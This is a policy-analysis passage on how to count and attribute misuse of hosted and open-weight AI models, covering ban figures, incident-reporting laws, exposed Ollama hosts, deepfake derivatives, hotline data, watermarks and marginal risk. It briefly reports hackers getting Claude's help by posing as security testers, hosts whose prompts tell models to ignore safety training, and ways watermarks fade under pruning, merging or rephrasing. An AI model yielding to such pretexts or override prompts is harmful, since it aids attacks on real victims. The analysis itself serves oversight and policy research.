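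Anthropic's account bans show how hard it is to interpret a count without knowing what produced it. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The figure for the second half of 2025 was 1.45 million, according to No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

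The eightfold rise in bans may reflect an equal rise in misuse, but it may also reflect more users, better detection or the removal of large batches of fake accounts. Anthropic gives no reason for the rise and does not publish the number of users or a breakdown by type of harm. It also bans users for breaching its commercial terms and its rules on which countries it serves, so some banned users may have harmed nobody. If a threshold had been set in 2025 at twice the existing number of bans, for example, it would have been crossed in 2026, and nobody outside the company would have known why.

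Appeals offer a partial check on the accuracy of bans. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans out of 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 11%, up from roughly 3% in the previous half-year. The company may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. The other 11 million include both users who broke the rules and wrongly banned users who gave up, so the reversal rate cannot be applied to them.

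An agency could reduce the penalty for diligence by measuring how much each provider misses. One way is to have auditors stage misuse from test accounts and record what share the provider catches, though staged misuse may be easier to spot than the real thing. Another is a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two separate searches. Suppose a provider finds 60 malicious operations in a year and outside researchers independently find 20, of which 12 are also on the provider's list. The provider has caught 12 of the researchers' 20, or 60%, so its own 60 probably represent about

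60 × 20 / 12 = 100 operations.

Tips like the one about the radio station could supply the second list. The estimate would be too low, because conspicuous operations tend to appear on both lists and quiet ones on neither. Still, a provider would no longer look worse for finding more of the existing operations, because the agency would be comparing estimated totals.

### What the law requires providers to report

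A legal duty to report can stop providers from choosing which cases to disclose. The clearest existing example is the US law that requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. Anthropic filed 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from hash matching. These counts are easier to compare than threat reports because every company reports the same category of material to the same recipient. But the law does not require services to search for the material, so the counts still depend on how much each company searches.

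The European Union's Digital Services Act requires regular reporting of content moderation figures. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), published under the act, covers certain features of Claude and describes how the company combines its own detection with reports from users. The act concerns illegal content and breaches of a service's terms, a much broader category than dangerous misuse of a model.

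The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

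A voluntary code of practice signed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google adds deadlines for the first report. A company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Companies are also asked to look beyond their own logs to sources such as police and media reports, which would help correct for weak internal detection.

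California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Misuse qualifies mainly when it results in a catastrophe, meaning that a single event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. For a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. In the cases that Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, so developers might not have to report even a very costly attack of this kind.

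The European definition would cover more. The French-speaking activist stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and a regulator could plausibly treat this as a breach of fundamental rights. Much of the fraud and propaganda in the threat reports would probably fall below both standards. That suits a rule about severe harm, but an agency that wanted to act on the combined harm of many smaller incidents would need a different duty.

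Under both laws, companies send the reports to officials, so an agency could use them to decide whether misuse had reached a threshold, but the public could not check the count. California exempts the reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Neither law requires a company to state how many conversations it examined or what share of misuse it expects to catch. The reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that has not looked for one has no deadline to meet.

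## Counting misuse of downloaded models

Nobody can count misuse of an open-weight model directly, because its developer has no logs of how people use their copies. Download figures are a poor substitute. A hospital may download a model once and use it for years, an automated system may download the same files every night, and a criminal may get a copy from a friend. Companies that host open-weight models could count misuse by their own customers, but they would miss anyone who runs the model on their own hardware. The total amount of use is also unknown, so even a complete count of misuse would not show what share of use is harmful.

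Researchers have to work from traces: computers left open to the internet, modified models on sharing sites, illegal images, attackers' scripts and news reports.

### Scanning for exposed computers

In January 2026 SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-mapping company Censys published *Silent Brothers*, a survey of publicly reachable computers running open-weight models. They looked for computers with Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the same computer, but an owner can open it to the internet, on purpose or by mistake.

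In 293 days of scanning, the researchers found 175,108 of these computers, or hosts, in 130 countries. About 30% were in China and 20% in the United States, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). The Hacker News (2026) lists Germany, France, South Korea and India among the other countries with the most hosts.

The total depends partly on how long the researchers kept scanning, because a longer scan would have picked up more of the short-lived hosts. They saw 36% of the hosts only once, while 13%, or about 23,000, accounted for 76% of all sightings.

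The researchers read system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave, to judge what the hosts were for. They could see these prompts for roughly a quarter of the models, and they judged that 7.5% of the visible prompts could enable harmful activity. Those prompts belonged to about 1.9% of all the models observed. The true share could range from 1.9%, if every hidden prompt were harmless, to about 77%, if every hidden prompt were harmful. Neither extreme is likely, but the scan does not show where in that range the true share falls.

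SentinelLABS found that at least 201 hosts, or about 0.1%, used standard prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety training. This figure is narrower but more reliable. SentinelLABS calls it a lower bound because it could count only the prompts it could see.

Neither figure measures misuse, because the researchers read settings, not conversations. A novelist may want a model without restrictions, and a fraudster can write scam emails with a model whose prompt looks ordinary. The owner of an exposed host may also be a victim. A stranger can use the machine to produce spam while the owner pays for the electricity, and on a home connection the traffic looks like the household's own. About 48% of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code, which could let an intruder do more than generate text.

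A careful criminal who leaves Ollama on its default setting does not appear in the scan. The method is best at finding careless people, and there is no reason to think they do the most harm.

In the scan, Meta's Llama was the most common model, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Restricting the next frontier release would not affect any of the hosts in the scan.

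### Deepfake models on sharing sites

The best-documented misuse of open models is making sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. Some of the evidence comes from small add-on files that users of open image generators often share. Each file adapts a base model to one subject, such as a particular person's face. Sites that host them publish each one's name, description and download count, so outsiders can count the files.

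*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined the listings of thousands of variants of two image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on two popular sites, Hugging Face and Civitai. It looked for variants that produce deepfakes, which it defines as depictions of identifiable people without their consent, and found nearly 35,000 on one platform alone. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since late 2022, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, which the Social Science Research Council reposted as *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. Most of the variants targeted women.

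This works out at roughly 430 downloads per variant. Downloads are a poor measure of how many images people make, since one person may download a file and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures with it. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) came closer to measuring actual use because it analysed more than 40 million images from Civitai as well as 230,000 models. It also found a disproportionate rise in sexual content and in deepfakes that target women.

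When researchers count derivatives, they can often tell which base model each variant modifies, an advantage the other methods mostly lack. An agency could therefore trace 10,000 harmful variants to one developer's release and 50 to another's. But the count covers only what people publish openly and label honestly. If a site banned deepfake models, its count would fall to almost nothing, while the copies people had already downloaded would still work. Some makers avoid the public sites altogether. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that on a single dark web forum in December 2025, analysts at a British hotline found 202 models for making sexual images of children.

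Rules aimed at frontier systems would miss most of these models. A person can make an add-on with an ordinary laptop, using far less computing power than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The base models are also well behind the frontier.

Britain has instead made it a crime to possess a model designed to create child abuse images, whatever the model's size. The offence was due to take effect on 29 June 2026, according to *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a summary by the British legal centre YJLC. Applying the law doesn't require counting misuse, because possession is illegal based on the model's purpose.

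### Hotline counts of abusive images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British hotline that finds sexual images of children on the internet and helps remove them. Its analysts check each item against the legal definition, so its figures count only confirmed illegal material.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%, 2026 Half-Year Figures Top* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 confirmed AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025. That is nearly three times the average pace of 2025. The new figure covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році вже* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Guardian's coverage. It is therefore not comparable with the better-known 2025 total of 8,029, which includes 3,443 videos.

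Figures for 2024 make the trend harder to interpret. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 items for 2024 and 2025 together, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. Only 13 of the 2024 items were videos.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | – |
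| Images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | – |
| Still images | About 7,000 | About 4,500 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |

If an agency had decided at the end of 2024 to restrict new image generators once the hotline's annual count doubled, the outcome in 2025 would have depended on which count it used. The combined total rose by about 15% and still images fell by about a third, so neither would have triggered the rule. Reports rose two and a half times and videos about 265 times, so either would have triggered it. All four counts come from the same hotline and cover the same offenders.

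A few prolific creators can also greatly change the number of items. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that some creators produce large sets of images of the same child, so the figures do not represent separate victims. The average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and about 16 in 2025.

Better models may make the count less complete. IWF analysts often recognise an image as artificial only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened. As generators become more realistic, analysts may mistake more of their output for photographs, and the AI count could stay flat while production grows. AI-generated material is still a small share of what the hotline handles, so even small sorting errors could noticeably change the AI count.

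The larger problem for a rule about open weights is that an image rarely reveals which model produced it. Files sometimes carry data naming the model and the software, but people can remove it. Offenders use adapted open models, which work offline and are hard to withdraw. But the Internet Watch Foundation also describes hosted services, including chatbot sites and "nudify" apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Its published totals do not separate misuse of these services from misuse of open models.

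Children's own reports have a similar limitation. Report Remove, a British service that helps young people get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* points out that these include pictures that someone may have altered with ordinary editing software.

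Police who seize a suspect's computer can find the model itself, which a hotline cannot. Convictions under Britain's new offence could eventually be counted by base model. The count would be accurate for the people who were caught but would leave out everyone else, and it would become available long after the images appeared.

### What investigators find after an attack

Hackers' scripts and logs can show that the hackers used a model and what they used it for. In August 2026 TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, drew on such material when it said that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The firm said Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and cheap to run, and has weak safeguards against being used for hacking.

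The finding is less informative about open weights than the headlines suggested. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a republished Bloomberg story on the research, doesn't give the number of attacks before or after, the dates compared or a definition of an attack. Doubling from 10 attacks to 20 would call for a different response than doubling from 1,000 to 2,000.

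TeamT5 also could not always identify the model. It says a group called Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was "likely" DeepSeek. It says two other groups did use DeepSeek. Grimfengxi used it to write code that exploits security flaws, and Teleboyi used it to collect internet addresses and map a company's domains. Other hackers used American hosted models. One group, Slime22, pretended to be a security tester to get Claude to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's network. The doubling therefore describes hackers who use AI in general, and nobody outside TeamT5 can tell how much of it involved DeepSeek.

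The story also does not establish whether the hackers ran downloaded weights or used a hosted service. Some details suggest downloaded weights. The researchers mention that hackers can customise DeepSeek, and they believe that Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese open-weight model, is too expensive for hackers to run. But a hosted service costs money too, and the story says that Teleboyi used "the platform", which could mean DeepSeek's own service. A recovered script could show which they used, because it contains the address it sends requests to. TeamT5 has scripts and logs, so it may know, but the published account does not include the answer.

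The difference matters because DeepSeek could have acted against accounts on its own service but not against downloaded copies. Whether the attacks would have increased anyway is a separate question.

TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), a security company's review of state-aligned hacking, found hackers using AI in more stages of intrusions in the first half of 2026. It describes China-aligned groups using AI to improve exploits and build malware. These findings make an increase in AI-assisted attacks believable, but they do not confirm TeamT5's figure.

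Forensic work is more useful on single cases, where investigators can establish what the model contributed. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, July 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who directed DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. According to the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), the AI-led attacks failed because they could not get past authentication, while the hacker's conventional, manual attacks succeeded and yielded stolen data. A simple tally of successful hackers who use DeepSeek would include this person, even though the confirmed damage came from the manual attacks.

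Most attacks never get this much attention. Investigators need the attacker's files, which they usually get because the attacker made a mistake or a victim hired them. A phishing email alone doesn't reliably show whether a model wrote it, or which one.

### How the OECD monitor counts incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards based on news articles. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. Each entry has a summary and an explanation of its label. The OECD marks both as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat the information as the official view of the OECD or its members.

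The OECD's entry for TeamT5's finding is titled *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI*. It classifies the event as an incident because the harm has occurred and AI was directly involved, which is a reasonable use of the definition. But the title attributes the whole increase to DeepSeek, which TeamT5 did not do, and the summary adds independent hackers to a figure about state-affiliated groups.

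The entry on the Ollama scan is even less accurate. According to OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), hackers are exploiting thousands of open-source models for scams, phishing and child abuse material. SentinelLABS and Censys had found computers that strangers could exploit and settings that might enable harm, but they had not counted any crimes. An agency that relied on the entry would record these opportunities for misuse as widespread misuse.

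Even with perfect summaries, the number of entries would not measure misuse. The lone hacker whose AI-led attacks failed has one entry, and so does the TeamT5 story, which covers at least four hacking groups and a company that sells hacking tools. A survey of 175,000 computers also has one. If journalists had written about each group in the TeamT5 story in a separate week, the monitor might have listed several incidents for the same set of attacks.

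The count also depends on press attention, because the monitor includes only attacks that journalists report. Editors are more likely to run a story about DeepSeek than one about an obscure model that does the same damage, so a rule based on the monitor would penalise developers for being well known. The count would rise if newspapers hired more technology reporters and fall when a war or an election dominated the news. An agency should use the monitor to find cases that deserve investigation.

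### Which of these counts could support a threshold

A usable series needs a stable unit, a repeatable method, and some link to the model that the rule would restrict. None of the five has all three.

| Evidence | What it counts | Link to a particular model | Possible role in a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet scans | Exposed computers and their settings | Strong | Early warning |
| Derivatives on sharing sites | Published variants and downloads | Strong, if labels are honest | Threshold for a base model, with checks |
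| Hotline data | Confirmed illegal images and videos | Weak | Threshold for a whole class of tools |
| Forensic investigations | Individual attacks | Strong in the best cases | Trigger based on a few severe, confirmed cases |
| News-based databases | Events that journalists covered | Depends on the article | Source of leads |

The IWF's series comes closest to measuring actual harm. An agency could set a threshold on it if the hotline reported stills and videos separately every half-year, along with how much searching its analysts had done. Because an image seldom shows which model made it, crossing the threshold could justify duties for all image generators or for the sites that share them, but not a ban on one developer's next release. To restrict a particular developer, the agency would also need a count of derivatives, which shows whose base models people are adapting. Once a restriction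 depended on that count, people who make derivatives would have an incentive to hide or mislabel their files, so the agency would need to test sample files rather than rely on their descriptions.

Hacking attacks that use downloaded models cannot feasibly be counted, but a threshold of one or two severe cases might work. Investigators would have to show from recovered files that the attackers ran a particular model's weights on their own machines, and that the model contributed materially to the damage. TeamT5's published evidence does not meet that standard, though its unpublished logs might. In fraud and propaganda, the finished text gives little clue to which model wrote it, and none of these sources provides a number that an agency could use to justify a restriction.

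## Tracing harm back to a release decision

Suppose investigators report that criminals used a particular open-weight model in a hundred break-ins. Before an agency restricts the developer's next release, it needs to know whether the criminals used AI, which model they used, and whether the break-ins would have happened if the developer had never published that model. People often treat these as one question, as the OECD's monitor did when it attributed to DeepSeek the entire increase in attacks that TeamT5 had reported.

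AI use often leaves traces in an attacker's files. Identifying the model is harder, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the model had not been released.

### Signs that an attacker used AI

Software for detecting AI-written text has had limited success, according to Bengio and colleagues, so investigators look for more specific traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group found some in COINBAIT, a set of fake web pages that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange to steal login details. The pages loaded images from Lovable, an AI service for building websites, and their code contained long explanatory log messages, which Google treats as a sign of AI-written code. These traces identify the website builder but not the model that wrote the code.

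Malware that contacts a model while running leaves a stronger trace. HONESTCUE, which Google observed in September 2025, sends a fixed request to Gemini, receives code in reply and uses it to fetch more malware. Anyone who examines HONESTCUE can see which service it contacts. If its author had used an open-weight model on a rented server, an investigator might have found only the server's address and whatever name the author had given the model.

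Even when an attack is clearly linked to an account on a hosted service, the account may belong to another victim, because criminals steal and resell API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to a model.

### A criminal service that misstated its model

The sellers of Xanthorox, a toolkit advertised on underground forums, said it was a custom AI that ran on its own servers, protected its users' privacy, and could produce malware, ransomware and phishing messages. Google's investigators found that it actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, which the sellers had connected with open-source tools. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had identified. The finding is more credible because it reflects badly on Gemini.

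An agency that believed the advertisement would have wrongly counted Xanthorox as evidence about models outside any provider's control and left the case out of its count for Gemini. A seller could also do the reverse, advertising access to an expensive commercial model but running a cheap derivative of an open-weight one, and the agency would then blame the wrong company. Google reports that criminals struggle to develop their own models, so investigators should be especially doubtful when a seller claims to have developed one.

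### Watermarks in text

A watermark is a pattern in a model's output that readers do not notice but software can detect. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. In one common method, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a "green list" of, for example, half the vocabulary. The scores of green tokens are raised slightly so that they appear more often. Someone with the key can then check for the watermark by reconstructing the lists and counting the green tokens.

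In an ordinary text of 200 tokens, for example, about 100 would be green by chance, and the probability of 130 or more is below 1 in 50,000. In a text of 20 tokens, the same proportion is 13 green tokens, and that many or more occur by chance about 13% of the time. The method therefore works poorly on short messages or a few lines of commands.

A company that hosts a model can watermark text as the model generates it, because the company controls the software that chooses the tokens. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip that step, so a watermark for an open-weight model has to be part of the weights. In July 2024, Partnership on AI judged in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that this was not yet technically feasible for language models.

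Researchers have since made progress. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, put a watermark into a model by changing only its last layer, which converts the model's internal state, h, into token scores. The original model calculates the scores as Uh, where U is a table of weights. The released version adds an offset, ΔW, to that table:

(U + ΔW)h = Uh + ΔWh.

The extra term favours different tokens in different contexts. To test a text, the developer calculates how much more probable it is under the released model than under the original. Bakshi and colleagues report that this test detects at least 99% of watermarked texts with a 1% false-alarm rate.

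The developer must keep the original weights secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other to recover the offset. The method therefore does not work for models whose original weights are already public. The typical score of an unmarked text also depends on who or what wrote it, so an investigator cannot give a single error probability for all texts. This could be a problem if the result became evidence in a dispute.

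Watermarks also weaken when users modify the model. *MarkTune* (2025) tested another watermark built into the weights, again allowing 1% false alarms.

| Change to the model | Watermarked texts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Pruning, which removes some of the weights | 84% |
| Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely | 75% |
| Merging, which blends the weights with another model's | 58% |

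People make all these changes for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a model onto a smaller computer, so a watermark can fade without anyone trying to remove it. The tests did not cover retraining all the weights or distilling the model into one with a different design.

Newer watermarks last longer. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes one that survived every merging method tested without worsening the original model's performance. But a user can also try to remove a watermark by asking another model to rephrase the text. Bakshi and colleagues' watermark is designed to resist this and does so better than earlier ones for open models, but heavy rewriting can still weaken it.

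### Fingerprints in models

A fingerprint identifies a model rather than a text. It is useful when police seize a computer or when investigators can send questions to a suspicious service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes several approaches. A developer can train a model to behave in an unusual way that only the developer knows to look for, or spread a pattern of small changes across its weights. Researchers can also compare the weights of two unmarked models to estimate whether one descends from the other.

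Modification weakens these methods too. Further training can remove an implanted behaviour. A merged model has several parents, which most methods for tracing descent cannot handle. A distilled model may have a different internal design from the model it learned from, so comparing their weights may reveal little. Someone who expects an investigation can combine several of these changes.

Checking one pair of models takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the relationships among all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Fingerprints are therefore more practical for an investigator with a seized model and a short list of possible parents than for an agency that wants to monitor every derivative.

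Few developers seem to use methods for tracing a model's origin. Casper and colleagues examined technical reports for ten widely downloaded open-weight models or model families, along with several image and video generators that people use to make deepfakes. None of the reports mentioned such methods, although some developers may use them without reporting it.

Finding a mark is fairly good evidence that a particular model was involved, but not finding one is only weak evidence that it wasn't. An agency that counted only misuse it could trace through marks would penalise developers for marking their models, while developers that didn't would appear to have clean records. The agency could reduce this problem by requiring marks on all models above a certain capability, but it would have little power over developers abroad.

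### Marginal risk

Even if investigators identify the model with certainty, the developer can reply that the attackers would have used something else. Marginal risk takes this into account:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-2 in 2019. Several years later, a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) then developed the idea into a six-step method. An analyst describes the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, presents evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties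 and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list and found that six had left steps incomplete. They concluded that those studies were not enough on their own to establish that open models had increased the risk, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. At the time, they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this purpose. But they were assessing the models of early 2024, and hackers have since used DeepSeek to write exploits, which is a reason to repeat the analysis. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. Photo-editing software could already produce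 such fakes, but once someone had adapted an open model to a particular person, people without editing skills could make them easily.

How much harm can be traced to a release depends heavily on the alternative it is compared with. The developer might have kept the model secret, offered it as a hosted service or published it a year later. Publication may add a great deal of risk compared with secrecy, but it adds less compared with hosted access if users can often get around the service's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a hosted version would have been safe.

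Developers now use marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with three open-weight rivals and its own hosted model o3. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little to intervene once the weights were public. It concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. It didn't give the rivals the same training, so the comparison probably overstated how much capability gpt-oss added beyond theirs.

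Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. They recommend the most intensive testing, with an outside audit, for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below that level.

In these cases, developers try to predict what a release will add. A misuse trigger requires the same comparison after the harm has happened.

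### An illustration: 100 attacks, of which the release caused 20

Suppose attackers used an open-weight model in 100 successful attacks. In 70 of them, a substitute would have worked just as well. In another 20, the attackers would have used a weaker tool with half the chance of success. In the last 10, they would not have tried. If pᵢ is the chance that attack i would have succeeded without the release, the number of attacks attributable to the release is the sum of (1 − pᵢ) over all the attacks.

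| Attacks | Without the release | Chance of success without it | Attacks due to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Attackers use an equally good substitute | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | Attackers use a weaker tool | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | Attackers do not try | 0% | 10 |
| **100** | | | **20** |

Of the 100 attacks that used the model, 20 are due to the release. If the agency's threshold is 50, counting all 100 would trigger the restriction, but counting only those 20 would not.

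The estimate depends heavily on how often the substitute would have worked. If it would have worked in only 90% of the 70 cases, the release would account for 27 attacks. At 80%, it would account for 34. Developers have an incentive to overstate how well substitutes work, so the agency should not rely on their estimates alone.

Some evidence comes from cases where attackers lost access to a model, such as the campaign against Japan's prime minister, which apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help. If investigators tracked what happened after many refused requests and account closures, they could see how often attackers gave up, switched tools or became less effective. But attackers who persist may be more capable than most, so a few conspicuous cases could make substitutes look better than they are.

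The table also leaves out ways a release can reduce harm. Some attackers may fail with a new model when their old methods would have worked, and defenders may use the model to stop other attacks. A full estimate would subtract the harm avoided in both cases.

Tracing harm is harder if two developers publish equally capable models in the same week. Attackers who use one could have used the other, so each developer can truthfully say that its release made little difference. Yet many of the attacks might not have happened if neither model had been published. The agency would have to estimate the combined effect of the two releases as well as the effect of each one.

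### Small increases that add up

The chief objection to relying on marginal risk is that a series of acceptable increases can produce an unacceptable total. Bengio and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues both raise it. Suppose ten successive releases each increase total harm by 5%. Together they multiply it by

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63,

an increase of 63%. A rule that allowed any release adding less than 10% would allow all ten, because each developer would compare its model with a world that already contained the previous ones. DeepSeek's release tiers, with their shifting standard, have a similar weakness.

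One response is to review the total periodically. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend in capabilities calls for a different release threshold. Such a review can catch gradual growth only if it uses a fixed baseline, such as the level of harm in a particular year. If an agency capped the total increase over that baseline at 25%, the first four releases in the example would pass, with a combined increase of about 22%, but the fifth would bring the total to about 28% and exceed the limit.

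The fifth developer could reasonably object that it had added no more risk than any of the others. The agency would also have to separate the effect of the releases from the effects of other changes, such as more people using the internet or criminals moving to a new type of fraud. A fixed baseline would let the agency measure how much harm had grown, but the agency would still have to decide which developers it should restrict.

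Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk. A developer would have to show that its model adds little risk beyond what already exists and that the model itself remains below a dangerous level. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss met both conditions. However, Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the company's "High" capability level if progress continues at a similar pace.

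Another reply is that defences improve too, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include them in their six steps. In the example, if better defences reduced total harm by 3% after each release, the total after ten would be about 20% higher instead of 63%. But the agency would need evidence that defences were improving at that rate, since banks may update fraud filters within weeks while a hospital may run outdated software for years.

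An agency needs the marginal risk to help estimate what one release contributed, and the cumulative total to judge whether society can tolerate another increase of the same size.

### How developers, modifiers, platforms and users share responsibility

Knowing what a release contributed to a harm does not settle who should be held responsible for it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues observed that there were no established norms for dividing responsibility for safety between the developer and the user of an open model. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that it was still unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

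Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing software Drupal, proposes in his dri.es essay *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the choices it controls. Partnership on AI takes a similar approach, using sexual deepfakes as an example. The table combines the two approaches.

| Party | What it controls | What it can do about sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and the release decision | Screen harmful material out of the training data |
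| Modifier | Further training and changes to safeguards | Keep or add content filters |
| Hosting platform | Which files it lists and what it tells people about them | Remove models made for this purpose |
| App builder | The finished product and its permissions | Detect abuse and let people report it |
| User | What to make and whether to share it | Refrain from making or sharing them |

When responsibility is divided, each party may assume another has dealt with the problem. Partnership on AI warns that this can mean no one acts, especially when developers give later users too little information. Restrictions can also disappear because, as Tse and colleagues note, people who upload derivatives do not reliably preserve the original model's terms of use. Someone who modifies a model may also publish it under a false name, leaving the developer and the platform as the only parties an agency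 can find.

Under the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, as Tse and colleagues describe them, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that gives a model powerful new hacking skills could therefore have duties of its own, while one that teaches it legal vocabulary probably would not.

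The original developer may still bear some responsibility for what people who modify its model do, since the release is its last opportunity to prevent misuse. Buytaert accepts this argument for catastrophes but not for ordinary fraud or abuse, where product builders, platforms and users can still act. This distinction is sensible, but it is less helpful when a criminal runs the model alone, because no product builder or platform is involved.

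Toh and Jain's proposal left open whether misuse of a derivative should count against the original model. The answer depends on why an agency is counting. If it wants to punish someone for an attack, the person who removed the safeguards and the person who carried out the attack are more obvious targets than the developer. If it is deciding whether the next model's weights should become public, it should count the derivative's misuse, because someone could probably modify the next model in the same way.

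### Why a policy threshold may need weaker proof than a court

In English and American civil cases, a victim seeking compensation from a developer generally has to show that the loss would probably not have happened without the developer's conduct. Suppose the victims of the 100 attacks in the illustration all sued, and this were the only legal question. The group of 70 would fail because a substitute would have worked. The group of 20 would also fail, because the standard requires a probability above one half and theirs is exactly one half. Only the last 10 would succeed, although the release accounts for 20 attacks.

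If the weaker tool had a 45% chance of success instead of 50%, all 20 victims in the middle group would pass this test. The number of successful claims would rise from 10 to 30, but the estimated number of attacks due to the release would rise only from 20 to 21. An all-or-nothing test may suit individual claims, but it is a poor way to measure the total effect of a release.

An agency setting a policy threshold needs a reasonable estimate of how many attacks the release caused and of how far that estimate could be wrong, but it does not have to identify which attacks those were. If the estimate were 20 attacks, with a plausible range of 15 to 35, the agency could justify acting under a threshold of 10 even though it could not prove the cause of most of the individual attacks. Under a threshold of 25, the same evidence would not settle whether to act. The agency could also lift its restriction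 later if better evidence emerged.

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting for conclusive data an "evidence dilemma". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for safety assurances before powerful models are released, although nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models.

Buytaert would set a higher standard for blocking a release. A government would need clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. This standard is stricter than a rough estimate, but it does not require proof that the model has already caused a particular disaster. The strength of evidence required should depend on what the agency intends to do. An uncertain estimate may be enough to require more tests or a short delay, but a lasting ban on publication needs much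 stronger evidence.

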